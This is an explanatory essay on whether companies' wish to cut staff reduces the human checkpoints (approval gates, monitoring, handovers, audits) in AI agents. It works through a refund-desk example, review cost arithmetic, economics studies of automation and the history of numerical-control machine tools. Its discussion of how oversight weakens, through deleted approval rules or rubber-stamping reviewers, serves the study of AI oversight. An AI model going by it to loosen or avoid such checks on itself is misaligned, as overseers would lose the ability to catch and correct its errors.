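# How buyers' wish to replace workers affects the autonomy and human oversight designed into AI systems

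## What does it mean to choose where a human checks an AI system?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps of a task, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Companies buy agents for work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, resetting passwords or writing software, and some hope to get the work done with fewer staff. But a company still has to pay any employee who approves an agent's actions, so buyers who want to save on wages may push the makers of agents toward systems that need less human approval. Human oversight may also be decreasing for other reasons, such as agents improving or people getting tired of clicking "approve".

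A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can place human checks at several points. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product teams, lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it requires judgement and involves exceptions. Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's agent reads the message, finds the order, compares the case with the returns policy and tells the payment system to refund $40. The shop could have an employee read every case and approve each refund before it is sent. It could require approval only for refunds above, say, $200. It could let all refunds go out while a supervisor watches a dashboard and steps in when something looks odd. It could have employees handle only the cases that the agent passes to them. Or it could let the agent work unsupervised and have someone check a sample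 of refunds at the end of the month.

These are all human checkpoints, points at which a person must or can approve, correct or stop what the system does. They differ most in what happens when nobody is paying attention. At an approval gate, the system waits until a person says yes, so a customer's payment is delayed if the employee who approves it is absent. Under monitoring, the system proceeds while a person watches and can intervene, so nobody stops its mistakes if that person is away. In a handover (also called an escalation), the system passes a case to a person because it cannot or should not finish it. This only works if something in the system detects that the case is too hard. In a training example from Salesforce, which sells AI customer-service agents, the agent opens a case and transfers the customer to a human representative, who can see the exchange so far. An audit happens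 too late to stop a payment, but it can lead to changes to a bad rule and sometimes recover the money.

Moving between these arrangements can take very little work. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a help page from the payments company, describes an approval step that a business can add to refunds. When a refund meets the conditions of a rule, Stripe pauses it and sends a request to a reviewer. The refund goes through automatically if the reviewer approves and isn't made if the reviewer refuses. If nobody answers within 14 days, the request expires. The conditions can concern the amount, the number of requests in a given period, or who is asking. An agent identifies itself to the payment system with a digital key, and the default rule requires approval for refunds requested with a key tagged "agent". The business's administrators can edit or delete that rule, so an agent that needed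 approval for every refund can be allowed to make them all without asking.

Companies also mix arrangements within one job. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, a business-automation company, sorted its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the AI agent acts without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

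### Agents, autonomy and five roles for a person

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts a definition from OpenAI that stresses accomplishing tasks independently with one from Anthropic that stresses a language model directing its own process. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies how people use agents, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Tools matter for human checks because a system without access to the payment account cannot send a wrong refund.

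Autonomy is how far the people who build and configure a system let it act without a person's involvement. It is different from the system's action-space, which is IMDA's term for the range of things the system can do at all. If the shop in the refund desk example blocks refunds above $200, it narrows the agent's action-space, and no employee has to be there. If it instead requires approval for those refunds, the agent can still issue them but has less autonomy. Stripe offers both options on the same settings page. A company can therefore remove people from a process and still limit the damage by also restricting what the agent can do.

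*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. It defines five roles, ordered from the least autonomous agent to the most. The right-hand column below applies each role to the refund desk.

| Role of the person | What the person does | Control the agent must offer | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent for parts of it | No action without the person's request or approval | A clerk handles the case and asks the agent to find the order |
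| Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can edit or take over its work | Transfer of control in both directions, and a shared view of progress | The clerk takes the disputes and the agent the routine returns; the clerk can step into any of them |
| Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences, and requests changes without taking over | Ways to give fuller feedback than yes or no | The agent asks how generous to be with a long-standing customer, then carries on |
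| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | Approval requests, with conditions that the person can set | A clerk signs off refunds above $200 |
| Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off-switch | A supervisor sees refunds go out and can only shut the whole agent down |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separable from its capability, so a developer can pick any of these roles for the same agent. In their example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer stay the same, but the user's role changes. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses, and summarises reports on demand. When the user is an observer, the agent finds the literature, downloads data, writes the analysis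 code and delivers a finished report. A developer can also require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a rather weak one run alone if the task is narrow enough.

If autonomy simply followed from capability, a buyer's wish to cut staff could not affect it. The refund rule suggests that autonomy can be set separately from capability, at least through approval gates, which a business can add or remove without changing the model. But the designer does not fully control autonomy. Anthropic describes the autonomy that agents exercise in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". A model that often stops to ask questions lowers it, and a supervisor who approves everything unread raises it, whatever the designer intended. Capability also limits autonomy, because few businesses would keep running an unsupervised agent that repeatedly paid the wrong people.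 The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning an autonomy level also depends on capability. An evaluator runs the agent without human help, then adds help until the agent reaches a chosen score. The least help needed determines the level, so the test comes close to measuring what the agent can do alone.

The five roles also fit the refund desk imperfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. At the refund desk, the user is the customer, and a shop wouldn't let customers approve their own refunds, so the roles make sense only for the shop's employees. IMDA adapts the scheme into four levels and avoids this problem by referring to a human instead of a user. One of its examples is an agent that needs approval only for payments above a predefined amount.

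### Who can make the choice

Several parties can decide where a human checks an AI system. The model developer can train the model to stop when it is unsure, as Anthropic reports doing with its Claude models. The product vendor (the company that builds and sells the agent) decides whether the product has an approve button and whether it is on by default. The buyer (the organisation that uses the agent) chooses the settings and decides how many people will answer the approval requests. In the January 2026 version of its framework, IMDA adds the suppliers of the tools that agents use, a group that would include a payments company with its own refund rule. IMDA also advises buyers to set out each party's obligations in their contracts, and to check that a product gives them enough control before they deploy it.

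The worker who uses an AI system often has the least say in how it is set up. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, point out that this person may not have chosen the system's autonomy, may not benefit from it, and may not be the one who formally answers for what the system does. Authority and accountability can fall to different people. One bank employee they interviewed had to explain loan refusals to customers, although the system had made the decision. A clerk at the refund desk could likewise end up apologising for refusals that the agent issued. Still, a worker who skims requests or approves them in batches changes how much checking happens, and so has some power over the outcome even without access to the settings.

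Regulators can require a human check or forbid its removal. EU law, for instance, places duties on both the vendor (the "provider") and the buyer (the "deployer").

Because so many people influence the decision, what a buyer wants, what a vendor builds and how the system runs in use can all differ. A shop that hopes to close its refund desk may keep every human check because its finance director insists. Another shop that only wants shorter queues may remove the approval rule in its first week of using the system.

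### The hypothesis and its rivals

Staff replacement means buying a system in order to employ fewer people, as distinct from helping the same people do more. The hypothesis is that staff replacement reduces human oversight through a chain of four links:

1. The buyer wants fewer staff.
2. This wish enters specifications, prices or contracts, where the vendor has a reason to respond to it.
3. The vendor builds fewer checkpoints, or makes them easy to switch off.
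4. The deployed system runs with less oversight.

A buyer's wish to replace workers may not carry through to the contract, the product's design or the way people use it. A buyer may talk to shareholders about smaller teams but leave them out of the tender. A contract may use outcome-based pricing, which charges for each completed result, such as a resolved customer query, yet the vendor may keep human approval steps because it loses customers when refunds are wrong. A product may have an easy off-switch that hardly anyone uses. Evidence about one stage is therefore not evidence about the others, and an announcement of job cuts tells us very little about approval settings.

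The simplest rival explanation is that human checks disappear because agents have become capable enough not to need them. If so, checks would disappear just as fast at a company with no plan to cut staff. This could be tested by comparing two companies that run the same model on the same kinds of refund. If the one that set out to shrink its service team has fewer checks, capability does not explain the difference. Timing would also help, because checks should change when a better model arrives if capability is the cause, but when a budget or contract comes up for renewal if the cause is the wish for fewer staff.

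Human checks remain because AI agents' reliability is limited. OpenAI advises product teams to hand a case to a person after the agent fails repeatedly, and to keep human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". If companies decide this way, checks should cluster where agents make mistakes, and error rates should predict their placement better than wages do. Even a buyer who badly wants to cut staff would keep people on the error-prone cases.

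IMDA recommends human approval for actions that may trigger liability and for irreversible ones such as payments. If legal exposure keeps approval steps in place, they should vary with the size of the possible loss and who has to bear it. A new law, or a contract clause that moves the loss from the shop to the vendor, should then change the approval steps even if the model and the staffing plan stay the same.

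User convenience matters because approving things all day is dull, and IMDA warns of alert fatigue in people who have to do it. Cases with no wages to save, such as a hobbyist turning off the approval prompts on a coding agent at home, help separate convenience from the wish to replace workers. If hobbyists drop checks as fast as call centres do, saving wages is probably not the reason.

Vendors may also want autonomy for its own sake. Feng and colleagues observe that companies and the press promote it as a paradigm shift, and that the usual benchmarks score agents on finishing tasks alone. The order of events can help distinguish this motive from buyers' demand for staff cuts. If vendors announce unsupervised agents before customers ask for them, and customers then put approval steps back in, demand for staff cuts did not start the push for autonomy. If approval steps disappear after large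 customers have asked for smaller teams, that demand probably played a part.

These explanations can be true together, and capability and staff replacement are the hardest two to separate. A company may want fewer refund staff for years but act only once AI agents are good enough. Better agents then make it possible to remove a human check, and saving on wages gives the company a reason to do so. Studying only agents that are already good enough, and comparing buyers who have staff to cut with buyers who have none, would partly separate the two explanations.

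Any such comparison needs a measure of oversight, and the available measures detect different things. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools, without running the agent. This takes little effort and shows what the vendor built. It would not show that the shop had deleted an approval rule in its payment settings, or detect what Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping, approval by someone who has stopped looking. An employee who clears a refund every four seconds and never refuses one still counts as an approval gate in both the code and the settings. To detect rubber stamping, IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

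## When does removing a human check pay the buyer, and does that steer invention?

A buyer who pays an employee to review an AI agent's work is buying protection against the agent's errors, and the protection can cost more than it is worth. Let *w* be the reviewer's hourly wage and *t* the time that one review takes, so that a review costs *w* × *t*. Let *e* be the share of cases the agent gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* the average loss to the buyer when an error gets through. A review then prevents an average loss of *d* × *e* × *L*, and it pays the buyer only if

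*w* × *t* < *d* × *e* × *L*

Suppose a reviewer at the refund desk earns $40 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, so a review costs $2.00. The agent gets 4% of cases wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of those errors, and each missed error costs the shop $50. A review therefore saves the shop an average of 0.70 × 0.04 × $50 = $1.40. The shop loses an average of 60 cents on each review, so it stops reviewing cases.

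But the shop may not bear the whole loss. If each error costs customers a further $50, in hours spent chasing the money and in bills they pay late, the review prevents $2.80 of harm for $2.00 and ought to stay. The shop drops it anyway, because half of the benefit goes to other people. The outcome also depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong:

| Agent's error rate | Cost of a review | Worth to the shop | Worth to shop and customers together | What the shop does | What would be best overall |
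|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.00 | $2.10 | $4.20 | Keeps the review | Keep it |
| 4% | $2.00 | $1.40 | $2.80 | Drops the review | Keep it |
| 1% | $2.00 | $0.35 | $0.70 | Drops the review | Drop it |

The rule doesn't include the buyer's motive, so a wish to cut staff can only affect the decision through the value of the reviewer's time. For example, imagine that two shops use the same agent. The first will dismiss its reviewers and save $40 an hour. The second has promised to keep everyone, and the next most useful work its reviewers could do, tidying up product listings, is worth $20 an hour. A three-minute review therefore costs the first shop $2.00 in wages and the second $1.00 in lost work. At an error rate of 4%, the first shop drops the review and the second keeps it. At 1%, both drop it, because the review is worth only 35 cents and almost any other use of three minutes is worth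 more.

With these numbers, the two shops behave differently only while the agent's error rate is between about 2.9% and 5.7%. Once the agent improves enough to fall below that range, neither shop reviews its work. A researcher who arrives afterwards sees two shops without checks and could reasonably attribute this to the better agent. The wish to cut staff affected only how early one shop stopped checking, which is why the effects of capability and staff replacement are hard to separate in data. A shop that plans no dismissals but has a backlog of work worth $60 an hour would drop the review even earlier than the shop that is cutting jobs.

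The rule depends on the buyer's estimates, and *L* is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose one error in a thousand costs the shop $30,000 and the others cost $50 each. The average loss is then about $80, the review is worth $2.24, and the shop should keep it. But an agent that makes 400 errors a month would more likely than not get through a one-month trial without an expensive one, and the shop would go on believing that *L* is $50. The rule also ignores that reviews let the buyer measure *e*. A shop that stops reviewing altogether won't easily notice if the agent gets worse. However, reviewers also delay good refunds and sometimes refuse them by mistake, so some reviews are worth less than the formula suggests.

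### Hours, posts and risky cases

Companies may aim to spend fewer hours on a job or to employ fewer people, but they rarely set targets for minutes per review. How they treat human checks depends on which of the two aims they have.

Suppose the refund desk handles 10,000 cases a month and an employee needs ten minutes for each. That takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff. If the agent does the work and an employee spends three minutes reviewing each case, the desk needs 500 hours, or about three staff. A manager told to halve the hours can therefore beat the target and keep every check. But a manager told to run the desk with one person would have to cut reviewing, because it is the only work the staff still do. That person could review about a third of the cases properly, or spend one minute on each and probably catch far fewer errors.

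A headcount target can also be met only by removing whole posts. Software that shortens each review from three minutes to two and a half saves about 83 hours a month, which counts in full toward an hours target but not at all toward a headcount target, because it is only about half a post. So a manager with a headcount target has little reason to make reviews slightly quicker and a strong reason to remove enough of them to free a whole person. Such a manager may even remove reviews that save more money than they cost. If the shop bore the full $100 loss per error, reviewing everything would cost $20,000 a month and prevent losses of $28,000, but a one-person target would still rule it out. This is the clearest way in which a wish for fewer staff could reduce oversight below what the buyer's own costs justify. The shop could also meet a headcount target without reducing oversight, for example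 by hiring an outside contractor to do the reviewing.

The shop could also review only the riskier cases. Suppose it can pick out 2,000 of them, such as those involving expensive items or customers with several recent claims, and the agent gets 15% of those wrong but only 1.25% of the other 8,000. The total is still 400 errors. Reviewing a risky case is worth 0.70 × 0.15 × $50 = $5.25, well above its cost. Reviewing an ordinary case is worth 44 cents to the shop, or 88 cents if customers' losses count too.

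| Policy | Reviewing hours a month | Cost | Losses prevented for the shop | Net result for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 500 | $20,000 | $14,000 | –$6,000 |
| Review the 2,000 risky cases | 100 | $4,000 | $10,500 | +$6,500 |
| Review nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The shop earns most by reviewing the risky cases, which takes less than one full-time person. This would be the right policy even if the shop had to pay for its customers' losses. Much of the conflict between saving wages and keeping checks therefore disappears if someone can tell in advance which cases are risky. Dayos's sorting of IT requests, which IMDA describes, follows the same idea. But if the shop's risk criteria are no better than chance, the selected cases have the same 4% error rate as the rest, and reviewing them loses money. The sorting may also depend on the agent's handover settings, in which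 the vendor also has a financial stake.

### Unchecked work as a rational choice

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this kind of comparison to a whole economy. In its theoretical model, firms automate a task when an agent can do it for less than the human wage. Checking the result is affordable only if it costs less than *B*, the most the firm will pay for safety. Tasks that meet both conditions are safe to automate. Firms also automate tasks in the "Runaway Risk Zone", which are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Each firm bets that its own share of the cost of a failure is smaller than the cost of checking, and leaves the rest of the risk to everyone else. The shop makes the same bet when it drops a $2.00 review that is worth $1.40 to the shop and $2.80 overall.

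In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of checking is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge, divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was worth backing, and is responsible for the decision throughout. Experienced checkers judge faster but are paid more, so checking becomes more expensive with experience if pay rises faster than speed. The model can explain why early AI products did well in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the output in seconds.

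Catalini and colleagues also expect human checking to weaken over time, even if no firm changes its policy. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and as agents take these over, fewer people gain the experience needed to check work. Firms could use a second AI system as the checker, which costs very little. But two systems that share an architecture are likely to share blind spots, so the firm would become more confident without being much safer. The proposed remedies include better monitoring tools, simulated practice for junior staff, and liability rules. In the model, liability raises *B*. At the refund desk, a law that made the shop compensate its customers would raise *L* from $50 to $100, and the shop would then keep the review even though the agent was the same.

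The core of this argument, that a firm bearing only part of a loss will spend too little on preventing it, is sound and fairly modest. The larger claim, that economies drift toward unchecked work unless governments and firms intervene, depends on assumptions that favor that result. In the model, agent work that nobody can afford to verify adds nothing to output, yet an agent that is wrong in 1% of cases gets 9,900 of 10,000 unreviewed refunds right. The error rate does not appear in the cost of checking, and the core model takes *B* as given, so a more accurate agent does not make a check less necessary, as it would in the refund example. Each task in the model is also either affordable to check or not, which leaves out reviewing a sample or only the risky cases.

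Part of the bottleneck comes from how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once a machine can run a check, such as a software test, they reclassify it as execution, so "verification" covers only the checks that still need a person. Their historical cases also don't test the mechanism. They cite Zillow's home-buying business, which overpaid for houses in 2021 by relying on an algorithm's prices, but the case doesn't show whether Zillow had weighed the cost of more human review and decided against it. The model gives good reason to expect that some buyers drop checks others would want them to keep, but no estimate of how many do.

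### Do labour costs steer invention?

So far the buyer has been choosing settings for an existing product. If wages also influence what vendors invent, buyers' wish to save on staff could shape products before any buyer configures them. The best evidence on this comes from factory machinery.

Factories rely on younger and middle-aged people for manual production work. As a population ages, these workers become scarce and expensive, which makes machines that can do their jobs more attractive. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers above 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. A rise of ten percentage points was associated with 1.6 more industrial robots per thousand workers, while the average increase over the period was three. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between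 countries in robot adoption. By their estimate, the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would be half as large if the two countries had aged alike.

Robots might also make places older, if young people leave when robots take the factory jobs. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later migration could not have affected, and found much the same relationship between ageing and robots. Ageing countries also imported more numerically controlled machines and automatic welding machines, but not more manual machine tools or computers. They patented and exported more automation technology, with no similar pattern for other technologies. It is therefore unlikely that they were just buying and inventing more of everything.

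Still, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how firms respond when ageing makes labour scarce and costly, whether or not those firms wanted to cut staff. A factory in Japan that cannot fill its vacancies, for example, may buy a robot without wanting to dismiss anyone.

In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether the wages customers pay change what machine makers work on. The relationship between these makers and their customers is closer to that between an AI vendor and its buyers. To identify automation patents, they searched the text of European machinery patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the technical categories in which those terms were common, and counted every patent in those categories as automation. To measure the wages that matter to each maker, they used the countries where it had sought patents before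 1995 as a guide to where it sells. A maker that had patented mostly in Germany would then be expected to respond mostly to German wages.

Hémous and colleagues found that when the wages of customers' low-skilled workers rose by 1%, machine makers filed between 2% and 5% more automation patents about two years later. The study covered 3,236 firms that filed automation patents between 1997 and 2011, with wage data from 41 countries. It compared firms from the same home country in the same year, so that a domestic tax reform or recession could not produce the result. The same firms' other machinery patents hardly responded to low-skill wages, with a statistically significant effect in only one of nine versions of the comparison, and a weak one. A general boom in demand for machines should have increased those patents too.

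Germany's Hartz reforms provided a second test. Between 2003 and 2005 they cut long-term unemployment benefits and social contributions on low-paid jobs, among other changes, which made low-skilled labour cheaper. Hémous and colleagues studied foreign machine makers that sold in Germany. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patenting grew about 27% less at a firm with a tenth of its market exposure in Germany than at a firm with none. The gap narrowed after 2010, perhaps because the reforms' effect was temporary or because of the recession.

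This is good evidence that a buyer's wage bill can influence a vendor's inventions, even across borders. It is harder to apply to AI agents, because the effect depended on whose wages rose. When high-skilled workers became more expensive, machine makers filed fewer automation patents, probably because automated machinery needs skilled people to run it. AI agents do office work, much of it well paid, and compete with some of the people whom factory automation made more valuable. Hémous and colleagues leave it to future research whether rising pay for skilled work has encouraged the development of AI.

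Both studies also measure automation without measuring human oversight. A patent for a welding robot that waits for an operator's approval before each weld counts the same as a patent for one that welds without approval. A numerically controlled machine tool counts as automation in the trade data whether or not the machinist is allowed to change its program. Higher wages could even lead to products with more human checkpoints, if a machine takes over the manual work and the worker who did it becomes its supervisor. The evidence therefore supports the idea that labour costs influence which tasks vendors automate, but it does not show whether they also influence where a person can step in.

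### The argument over too much automation

Inventions that respond to wages are not necessarily bad, but some economists think markets produce too much automation because the person deciding does not bear all the costs. The shop drops a review its customers would want for much the same reason.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, distinguishes automation, in which a machine replicates what people already do, from augmentation, in which it lets them do new things. He argues that three groups lean too far toward automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people show that the goal is achievable. Managers find it easiest to replace a person with a machine one task at a time, since they can leave the rest of the business alone and measure the saving. Labour is also the biggest item in almost every company's budget. Legislators tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021,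 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

Brynjolfsson illustrates the tax point with two firms that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages. The "trap" in his title is political, because people whose work nobody needs have little power to demand a share of what the machines produce, so a society that automates too much may find it hard to change course.

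Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the study of ageing and robots, also argues that AI research follows too narrow a path. His example is teaching, where developers have automated parts of the job, such as grading. They could instead build systems that help teachers adapt material to each student in real time, which would make teachers more productive and might increase demand for them.

Both economists identify real pressures, but evidence that automation responds to costs does not show that there is too much of it. Showing that would require comparing what automation saves the firm with what it costs everyone, as the table of error rates does for a single review. Brynjolfsson's essay describes the incentives without measuring how much they distort invention. He points out that augmentation mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which median wages grew more than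 tenfold. Private firms produced much of that augmentation, so his worry depends on AI being different from earlier technologies.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that automating one person's task can augment someone else. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps made that knowledge available to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the same maps, combined with ride-hailing apps, let millions of people without the training earn money by driving. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone when the three economists wrote. (That comparison counts heads and not hours, so it overstates the growth in work if many Uber drivers drive only occasionally.)

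An adapted version of a model by Acemoglu supports the argument. In it, a product requires two tasks, one that only specialists do well and one that anybody can do. Without AI, firms hire specialists for both. If AI takes over the specialist task, firms can hire anyone for the other. Total pay in the industry can then rise, provided there were many non-specialists to begin with and they become scarce enough to bargain for a share of the gain. If everyone was a specialist to begin with, as in Acemoglu's version, pay can fall. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many people are available for the remaining work and whether firms must compete for them, which are questions of fact.

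The taxi example also has a drawback for human oversight. A driver who never learned London's streets may not notice when the map suggests a bad route, whereas one who spent years learning them will. The new driver has more opportunity but a lower *d* in the review rule. Another of their examples, a software company's call centre, keeps more of the human check, because the AI system suggests replies during the call but the employee still deals with the customer. Both cases combine automation with augmentation, so we can't tell from either label whether a person can catch the system's mistakes. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) goes further and calls the whole distinction vague and "empirically undertested".

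Even a firm that would prefer to keep people working alongside AI may feel unable to unless its competitors do the same. In an MIT Sloan article, Catalini doubts that calls to limit AI to augmenting human work would survive competitive pressure. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models one form this pressure could take. The firms in the model are local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all use the same AI models. Each can keep a full team of specialists working with the AI or let the AI replace part of the team. The team customises and verifies the work, so clients pay more for it and the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales. But the firm owes salaries even in a bad month, whereas it pays for AI only when it uses it.

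Suppose that keeping its full team lets a firm retain an extra ten cents of every dollar of sales, and that replacing part of the team would save $200,000 a year. Keeping the full team is more profitable if annual sales exceed $2 million, so a firm with sales of $2.2 million keeps everyone. If other firms in the city lay off specialists, who then spend less locally, the firm's sales might fall to $1.8 million. Keeping the full team would then bring in an extra $180,000 but cost an extra $200,000, so this firm would cut staff too, and its former employees would also spend less. Banerjee and Wang show that, in the range where both outcomes are stable, every firm earns more when all keep their teams than when all automate. But no firm gains by rebuilding its team while the others stay automated.

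Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms in the industry pay firms that keep their teams. The payments would end once the teams are back. Whether a temporary payment would be enough depends on the model. They also discuss a rival model by Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in which each firm gains from automating regardless of what the others do, and only a permanent tax or subsidy would preserve the jobs.

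The trap arises only if laid-off specialists cannot quickly find equally well-paid work nearby and the firms sell largely to local customers, as many law offices do but an online shop does not. Most importantly, it depends on Banerjee and Wang's assumption that a human team improves the service by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of running the AI. If AI working alone came to match the team's quality at the same running cost, firms would have no reason to rebuild their teams, even in a booming market. In their theory, buyers therefore have a commercial reason to keep people who can verify an AI system's work only as long as clients notice the difference in quality and pay for it.

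## Why did factories get numerical control and not record-playback?

The history of machine tools provides some evidence about who gives machines their instructions, something that counts of patents and imported machines do not record. In the 1940s and 1950s, American engineers developed two ways to automate the same machine tools. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing, without the machinist. Numerical control became standard across the industrial world, and record-playback almost disappeared from machine tools.

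The historian David F. Noble gave the best-known explanation in an essay, *Social choice in machine design* (1979), and a book, *Forces of Production* (2011; first published 1984). He argued that numerical control won partly because managers wanted to take decisions away from machinists. If he was right, buyers' attitudes to their workers can influence where designers leave room for human judgement, as well as how much machinery they invent.

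### Two ways to make a tape

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts a metal block to the required shape, size and finish. Before automation, a machinist read the drawing, chose the order of the cuts, and moved the block and the cutter with cranks and handles. The machinist also decided how fast to cut, stopped to measure, and judged by touch, sound and sight whether the cut was going well. Making these decisions gave machinists some power over output. As Noble describes, they could work below their top speed to protect a piece rate, make a job last or keep some time for themselves. Managers found this hard to stop because the skills needed to make good parts also let machinists slow the work down.

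Some factories already used tracer control, in which a stylus follows the outline of a template and the cutter copies its movements, much as a key-cutting machine does. In *Continuous Path*, a history of automatic control in British industry, Hamilton (1997) explains that a complicated part needed several templates, so someone had to keep stopping the machine to change them, and the factory had to index and store them all. Tracers were therefore economical only in long production runs, whereas most machine tools make small batches. Engineers wanted a machine that could switch to a new part when someone changed a tape. Wartime work on aiming guns had already given them motors that could follow electrical signals precisely, so the hard part was getting the machinist's knowledge onto the tape.

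In 1947, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a system that recorded a machinist's work directly. The machinist interpreted the drawing and made the first part in the ordinary way. Sensors turned the machine's movements into electrical signals, which a magnetic tape stored on separate channels. On playback, motors moved the machine to match the tape, to within a thousandth of an inch. The system could also record a stylus following a template, and the factory could then throw the template away. If the machinist made a mistake, the shop could erase that stretch of tape and record it again.

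In 1950 the Gisholt Machine Tool Company of Wisconsin hired Leif Eric de Neergaard, the inventor who coined the name "record-playback", and it went on to build a similar system. His assistant, Hans Trechsel, saw that recording kept an expensive lathe out of production, so he designed a separate console. A machinist set dials and pressed buttons for each movement, much as at a real lathe, and the console recorded the result. This freed the lathe for production, but machinists still did the programming.

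Both record-playback and numerical control were meant to let factories employ fewer skilled people. Record-playback's promoters at GE wanted a few excellent machinists to make tapes so that lower-paid workers could run the machines. Noble notes that most developers of both systems expected the operator to do little more than load and unload once the tape existed, and did not provide a way for the operator to step in. The two systems differed in who decided how to cut each new part.

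John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, was using a computer to calculate where to drill holes along a curved template when he realised that he could use the calculations to position the drill directly. In 1949 he won a contract from the US Air Force to develop the idea for aircraft parts, and he hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do most of the research. The laboratory demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

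To make a tape for such a machine, a programmer first turns the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, and then into a path for the cutter. Suppose the part is a flat disc with a radius of 2 inches and the cutter has a radius of half an inch. The centre of the cutter can't follow the edge of the disc, because it would cut half an inch too deep. It has to follow a larger circle, with a radius of 2.5 inches. If the machine moves only in straight lines, the programmer must replace this circle with a polygon. With *n* equal sides, the cutter strays from the true circle by at most

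2.5 × (1 − cos(180°/*n*)) inches

To keep this error below a thousandth of an inch, the programmer needs 112 moves. Each move becomes a line of numerical code, with instructions for the cutting speed, and the code goes onto a punched tape. A tape reader at the machine turns the holes into electrical signals for the motors.

A machinist with a rotating table could cut the same disc in one sweep. But a curved wing panel may need a cutter that moves in three directions and tilts in two more, which engineers call five-axis machining. No machinist can turn five handles in perfect coordination, whereas a computer can calculate the path. The programmer, though, had to anticipate everything, and often discovered mistakes only when someone tried the tape on the machine. At MIT, graduate students wrote the first programs by hand, which took so long that programming soon became the project's main subject.

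### The Air Force as customer

Few companies would pay for numerical control themselves. MIT and the Air Force campaigned to interest toolmakers and aircraft companies, but according to Noble's essay, only one firm, the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis, put in its own money before 1953. Even that overstates private investment, because in the book, Giddings and Lewis paid MIT for equipment while working on a contract from Lockheed, which had Air Force funding. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on developing numerical control and getting it into factories.

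In 1955 the Air Force created a market for numerical control, which until then had been a research project. Shortages of machine tools had slowed mobilisation for the Second World War and the Korean War, so the Air Force was buying large machines to stockpile. William Webster and other enthusiasts in its supply command persuaded it to specify numerical control instead of tracer control for some of them. They also arranged to put the machines to work in contractors' factories instead of storing them. The Air Force ordered 63 new machines and paid to convert 42 existing ones, when only three numerical control systems existed anywhere. It also paid the contractors to learn how to use and maintain them.

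Toolmakers now had good reason to join in, and their industry's spending on research and development rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957. But because the government was paying, they competed to meet the Air Force's performance demands and had almost no incentive to design machines that small workshops could afford.

The Air Force also wanted factories to be able to exchange programs, so that production could move quickly in a war. This was difficult because, by one estimate, aircraft companies were using more than 40 programming languages. Douglas Ross, a mathematician at MIT, designed a general language called APT, short for Automatically Programmed Tools. It could describe five-axis work, and a separate program translated the result for each make of machine. APT was flexible but needed a large computer and highly trained programmers, and it was unreliable for years. Many aircraft companies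 had simpler languages that suited their work, but their senior managers imposed APT because the companies depended on Air Force contracts.

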